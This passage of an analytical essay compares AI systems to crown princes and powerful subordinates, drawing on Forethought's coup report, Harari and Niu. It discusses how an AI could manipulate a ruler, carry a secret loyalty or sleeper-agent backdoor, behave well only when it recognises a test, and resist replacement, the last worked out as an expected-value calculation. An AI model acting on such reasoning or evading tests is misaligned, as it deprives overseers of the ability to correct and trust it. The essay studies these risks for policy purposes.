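MacAskill, however, expects a global dictator to be unusually likely to have traits such as sadism, narcissism and psychopathy. He also thinks moral progress often depends on people having to defend their views, which a dictator never has to do. A ruler can ask for a flattering adviser as easily as an honest one. His no longer needing to exploit his subjects is little comfort, because he would not need them for anything else either. Leopold II was a tolerable king to the Belgians while his agents brutalised the Congo, where nobody could hold him to account.

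Even the optimists accept that a true sadist with this much power would be a catastrophe. Nobody has held power of this kind, so there is no direct evidence about what it does to people. The optimistic argument also applies only once the ruler is safe, and until then he has all the usual reasons for fear and perhaps some new ones.

### Inheriting access

When the ruler dies, somebody may inherit an AI that obeys whoever holds a particular office or a credential such as a cryptographic key. An ordinary crown prince has to win over officers and officials, which takes years and gives the ruler time to notice, but the heir to an automated state might need only the credential. Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups lists exclusive access to powerful AI as a factor that would make coups more likely.

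In Zhou's account, a ruler can watch her heir's power grow and act in time. But if a credential controls the AI, an heir who obtained it could go from having almost no power to having nearly all of it in an afternoon. The ruler would have no warning, so she might have good reason to distrust even a weak heir.

The ruler could keep the credential to himself, but then his death might leave an army that nobody can command. If he gives his heir a copy, the heir can use it right away. If he arranges for the heir to receive it only after his death, the heir would have no reason to depose him but would still have a reason to kill him, and whoever certifies the death would hold great power. He could also split the credential among several people so that none could act alone. They would still have to agree on what to do after he died, so the coordination problem would remain, though among fewer people.

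Tying the AI to an office leaves open who holds the office. When Cameroon had no Senate, an AI ordered to obey the constitutional successor would have had nobody to obey. In Chad and Togo, it would have had to choose between the constitutional successor and the dead president's son.

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI could let people make commitments they cannot later revoke. They apply this idea mainly to treaties and military threats, but it might also extend to succession. A ruler could, for example, order his automated army to protect the heir's title and to ignore the heir's commands until the ruler's natural death. Neither man would then have much reason to strike first. This would work only if the ruler could not cancel the order, and an autocrat may not want an army that can refuse his commands.

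### How a company passes on control

Companies that develop AI already have written rules about who controls them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set out its rules in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed that October when it applied to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly own a company that holds one special share, which carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of Anthropic's board, and its trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in Anthropic.

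Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, their share follows the split among the public's votes. It disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The trust's special share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust will run the company once enough founders have gone, but that until then the founders and employees together can overrule it.

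These rules give an ambitious founder little to gain from a colleague's death or departure, whereas an autocrat's heir gets everything at once when the autocrat dies. The founder would go from one of seven to one of six, and would still need most of the others to agree. Even if he drove out five of them, the special share would expire after 90 days.

The founders are also subject to courts, so if one of them tried to vote the share alone, the others could sue. By contrast, when Mnangagwa overthrew Mugabe, the army's choice between the two men mattered more than any legal claim.

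Legal control can still fail when the people who do the work reject it. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and he returned within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. A critic quoted in Fortune (2026) says that Altman is still there and that all the board members who cared about safety have gone. Since a restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has had the power to appoint every director. A foundation does not die, so this settles who inherits formal control, but the 2023 board also had formal control and could not keep Altman out.

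Anthropic's share rules determine who can elect directors, but they do not by themselves stop someone with the right credentials from misusing a model. A court can punish the misuse only while the state is stronger than the person responsible. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a company at the technological frontier might one day be able to build its own automated army very quickly. With such an army, its founders could ignore a court as easily as an autocrat can.

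## Can an AI given a ruler's powers become the dangerous heir?

An heir has a recognised claim to rule next, while a powerful subordinate has only the authority his ruler has lent him. Either can overthrow a ruler, but courtiers gather around an heir because they expect to serve him. A subordinate who wants the throne needs a claim to it as well as an army. Pepin the Short already governed the Frankish kingdom as its chief minister, but he sought the pope's approval before he deposed King Childeric III in 751 and became king himself. Japan's shoguns governed for most of seven centuries but never took the throne from the emperors.

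An AI that ran a ruler's police, budget and army would resemble a subordinate more than an heir. No law would make it next in line, and no courtier would expect a reward from it. It would become an heir only if the ruler announced that it would govern after his death. Writers who discuss the danger from such an AI mostly have subordinates in mind, so the comparison with a crown prince is an inference.

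### Loyal ministers and able ones

Dictators often seem to prefer mediocre ministers. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin explain why in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), which the political scientist Scott Gehlbach calls the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies. A competent minister is better at judging which plots against the ruler would succeed, and therefore when he would gain from betrayal.

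Suppose three plots in ten would succeed. A minister gains 10 from joining a successful plot, loses 5 from joining a failed one, and gets 0 from staying loyal. If he cannot tell which plots will succeed, he expects 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5 = −0.5 from joining one, so he refuses them all. An equally greedy minister who can always tell joins the three that will succeed, so he is far more dangerous to his ruler.

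In Egorov and Sonin's model, the minister decides whether to support someone else's plot. Gehlbach, Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja are developing a model in which the right-hand man can also try to take the dictator's place, which is closer to Herz's problem.

A ruler can put up with a dull general but would have little reason to use a dull AI. If a highly capable AI had any goal that the ruler's fall would serve, the judgement that made it useful would also help it decide when to act against the ruler.

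### Winning over one person

An AI might not need to remove the ruler if it could manipulate him. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, points out that no Roman emperor fell to a democratic revolution, but subordinates killed, overthrew or manipulated dozens of them. A dictator who brings in a powerful AI acquires a subordinate far more capable than he is. An AI that controlled the dictator would control the empire, and Harari thinks manipulating a paranoid dictator would be "like stealing candy from a baby."

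Democracies spread decisions among many people and organisations, and their courts, press and elections can correct mistakes at the centre. An AI would presumably have to win over far more people to control a democracy than a dictatorship, though Harari leaves this comparison largely implicit. He also discusses the possibility that AI will instead favour dictatorships, because it can process the volume of information that overwhelmed Soviet planners. He replies that AI makes mistakes too, and that a dictatorship has no mechanism for correcting them.

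Harari's evidence is about human courtiers, so it cannot show how easily an AI would do the same. A paranoid ruler might also distrust the AI, or consult several AIs and compare their answers.

Having many decision-makers also doesn't help much if they all rely on the same system. In August 2025 Anthropic and the US government's purchasing agency announced an agreement to supply Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for government users, to all three branches of the federal government, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). There is no sign that this weakened the separation of powers. But if all three branches came to depend on one model, a single hidden fault could affect them all.

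### When drafting becomes deciding

A ruler can also lose power without anyone trying to manipulate him. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) describes how a ruler may keep the formal right to decide while practical power passes to whoever prepares his decisions.

In 1380 the first Ming emperor abolished the office of prime minister to hold all executive power himself. One man could not handle all the documents that arrived from the provinces, so the court came to rely on a Grand Secretariat. Its secretaries read each document and attached a slip of paper with a proposed reply. The emperor approved the draft or wrote a different answer with the vermilion brush, which only he could use. He could approve a draft in a moment, but to reject one he had to reconstruct the reasoning and write a new reply while other documents waited, so he usually approved the draft.

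Niu expects officials to treat AI drafts the same way. The drafts are fluent even when they are wrong, and checking one properly means repeating the work the AI was supposed to save. An official who overrides the system and makes a mistake takes the blame, whereas one who follows it can point to its usual reliability. In the 2023 US case *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawyer filed a brief citing precedents that ChatGPT had invented.

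Niu draws two further parallels from Chinese history. Under the Tang dynasty, eunuchs who carried urgent military messages gradually gained the power to decide which reports the emperor saw first. Software that selects which documents a language model reads has a similar influence over the model's answer. Niu also compares the tendency of language models to agree with their users to an episode from the Qin dynasty, in which the chancellor Zhao Gao presented a deer at court, called it a horse, and later punished the officials who had contradicted him. This comparison is looser, because Zhao Gao frightened officials into repeating his lie, while a flattering model repeats whatever the user already believes.

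Niu's statistical evidence addresses a different question, whether AI failures become publicly visible, using data from ten democracies between 2016 and 2024. After a government put more of its services online, its country was less likely to have any AI incident recorded in a public database the following year. The main estimate uses only 80 observations and is not statistically significant at the conventional 5 per cent level. A second estimate is significant at that level but covers just six countries. Niu also accepts that the same pattern would appear if a government really had become safer.

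These data do not test whether people who approve AI drafts stop making the decisions. To argue that they do, Niu relies on the Ming analogy, psychological research into deference to automated advice, and individual cases. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, for example, an algorithm with no ambitions of its own did great harm by classing families as likely fraudsters. Officials had the authority to review the families' files, but in practice they could not overcome the label.

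The drafter's power in the Ming case also had a limit, since no grand secretary took the throne. Zhang Juzheng dominated the government for ten years while the Wanli emperor was young, but after Zhang died the emperor stripped him of his titles and confiscated his family's property.

### Power, prize and fear

The danger a crown prince poses depends on his power, his desire for the throne, his fear of removal and the ruler's ability to replace him. An AI could have as much power as a crown prince or more, and would gain it as quickly as the ruler handed over tasks.

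The comparison between an AI and a crown prince is weakest in what each would gain from taking power. A prince who takes the throne gains wealth, status and safety for his family, none of which has obvious value to an AI. An AI might still have a goal that controlling a state would help it achieve, depending on how it was trained.

An AI that places no value on the throne could still resist the ruler to avoid being replaced. Suppose such an AI takes the place of the threatened heir in the earlier example, with the same 30 per cent chance of winning. Replacement counts as a loss of 5 because it would stop the AI from completing a task. If the AI resists, it has a 70 per cent chance of failing and being replaced anyway, so its expected loss is 0.7 × 5 = 3.5. If it submits, its expected loss is 5 times the probability that the ruler will replace it. Resisting is therefore better once that probability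 passes 70 per cent. The human heir, who also wanted the throne, rebelled at 50 per cent.

In this example, an AI with a slight preference against being replaced would resist at the same point as one with a strong preference, because a failed attempt would leave it no worse off than accepting replacement. An AI with no such preference would have no reason to resist.

A ruler can check an AI in ways he could never check his son. He can put a copy through thousands of simulated opportunities for treason, retrain it if it misbehaves, and go back to an earlier version if the retraining fails. But an AI that was good at recognising a real opportunity might also recognise a simulated one, and behave well only in the test. Copying is also dangerous because a disposition to rebel in one copy would exist in all of them, whereas human conspirators have to find one another and risk betrayal.

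Replacing the AI also becomes harder as the ruler grows more dependent on it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the US Department of War declared Anthropic a security risk in March 2026 and barred its contractors from using the company as a subcontractor, but required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. The department had been using Claude Gov for about a year. A ruler who had relied on one system for twenty years might have nobody left who could do its work.

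This dependence might make open conflict less likely. In Zhou's model, a ruler close to death tolerates a strong heir because she would lose too much by removing him. A ruler who could not govern without his AI would be in a similar position, so the AI would have little to fear from him. The ruler would be safe from the AI only in the sense that the Ming emperors were safe from their secretaries, and he would no longer be able to change his mind.

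Niu suggests several ways to keep human control real. The system could record which documents it left out, and officials could be required to inspect the evidence and give reasons before approving an important draft. Each draft could come with an argument against it. Evaluators independent of the developers could have the power to block a release. These measures all take time, and a ruler who turned to AI because he had too much to read may not want to read objections as well.

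### Can an AI be loyal?

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that leaders could have AI workforces whose loyalty never wavers. Harari, by contrast, calls AI an agent rather than a tool, and thinks a dictator would have no chance of controlling an AI more powerful than himself.

Another objection is that a machine's obedience is not loyalty. A loyal officer may stay with a ruler who has lost his palace and treasury, but a machine that obeys a credential will serve whoever steals it. For most purposes, a ruler does not need his army to feel attached to him as long as it obeys. But he would be relying on the accuracy of the AI's training and the security of its controls, and the AI would be perfectly loyal only if both were perfect.

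Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar do not expect such obedience by default, because they think there will be pressure to make AI follow the law and ethical norms, particularly in armies and governments. They worry that leaders will push for obedience instead. In one of their scenarios, a country rushes to buy military robots during a confrontation with a rival. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state but don't settle which comes first, so the robots carry out some illegal orders.

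They also consider a leader who stages a coup with AI that only appears to be loyal. His coup might succeed until the AI systems seized power themselves. By then he would have gotten rid of most of the people who could have helped him.

### The people behind the AI

An AI with no ambitions of its own could still serve a person who had them. It might have a secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition to serve someone other than its apparent principal. Like a crown prince, the executive or official it secretly served could want to rule and fear dismissal, and the AI could supply the power they lacked.

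A secret loyalty might be harder for a ruler to detect than the threat from an ordinary crown prince. Zhou's ruler can see her heir growing stronger, while a ruler whose army had a secret loyalty would see each new squadron of drones as adding to his own strength.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think the leaders of AI projects pose the greatest risk of this kind, especially if AI has replaced the employees who might have noticed. An entire workforce could come from one compromised system, which could also pass its loyalty on to later systems. The evidence so far consists of demonstrations. Researchers have built "sleeper agents", AI models that hide their goals until they can act on them, but these are a long way from a secretly loyal army. Forethought expects careful testing before any military deployment, but warns that tests could miss a secret loyalty if the developer were technically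 far ahead of its overseers.

Exclusive access to powerful AI adds to the danger. A small group with better systems than anyone else could use them to plan a coup, develop weapons or hack the state's existing military robots. The group would need few human accomplices, so fewer people could expose the plot. All these risks depend on AI that surpasses the best human experts in the relevant fields.

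Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI developers to set rules against their models helping with coups, have independent groups test whether the models follow those rules, and audit the models, training data and code for secret loyalties. They also want developers to have security that even their own senior executives can't get around, and to share information and capabilities with several independent parties. They say governments should buy military AI from more than one supplier and ensure that no single person can direct enough of it to stage a coup.

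These proposals are for democracies, although many of the principles apply more widely. An autocrat would gladly audit his suppliers and keep them competing, much as Mugabe played his possible successors off against each other. But he would reject the rule against one person controlling the army, because he intends to control it himself. Without that rule, anyone who can take his place in the chain of command can use his whole arsenal.

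### A supplier the government did not trust

The US government has already been in court over whether it can trust the company behind an AI model. In late 2025 the Department of War asked Anthropic to let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In early 2026 the government labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic's lawyer Kelly Dunbar argued that this label is typically for companies from countries the US views as adversaries, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

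The department used two different laws, so the dispute went to two courts, which reached opposite results. In August the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The government had first argued that Anthropic could access Claude through a back door after delivery, but by then neither side disputed that the company had no such access. Anthropic also could not enforce its two restrictions technically or see directly how the department used the model. Only "trust" still set it apart from other suppliers, and the court found no articulable reason to believe that Anthropic would sabotage its model.

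At the hearing in the other case, Judge Gregory Katsas suggested that the department's worry did not depend on a kill switch. "The model is unpredictable," he said, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The government's lawyer cited the prospect of "new red lines" and Anthropic's increasingly hostile posture in negotiations. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Katsas wrote that the secretary of war had acted within his authority, because weighing the risks of new technology was part of his job. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, and in October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

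Neither court found that Claude had a secret loyalty. The appeals court upheld an official's judgement about risk, which requires much less than proof of wrongdoing by a supplier. But a company shapes a model before delivering it, so the lack of a back door does not by itself show what the model will do. The government's distrust resembles that of Zhou's ruler, who may remove an heir because of what the heir could do later.

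A ruler may see a supplier's power to refuse him as disloyalty, while his subjects may see it as protection. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers' government contracts include rules against helping with coups, and they value terms that a leader cannot remove on his own. Anthropic's restrictions were weaker because they existed only on paper, but the government still treated the company's insistence on them as a reason for distrust.

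Dunbar argued that a department which did not trust Claude could stop buying it. That would end its dependence on Anthropic, but it would then have to trust another supplier or build its own model. The department conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.
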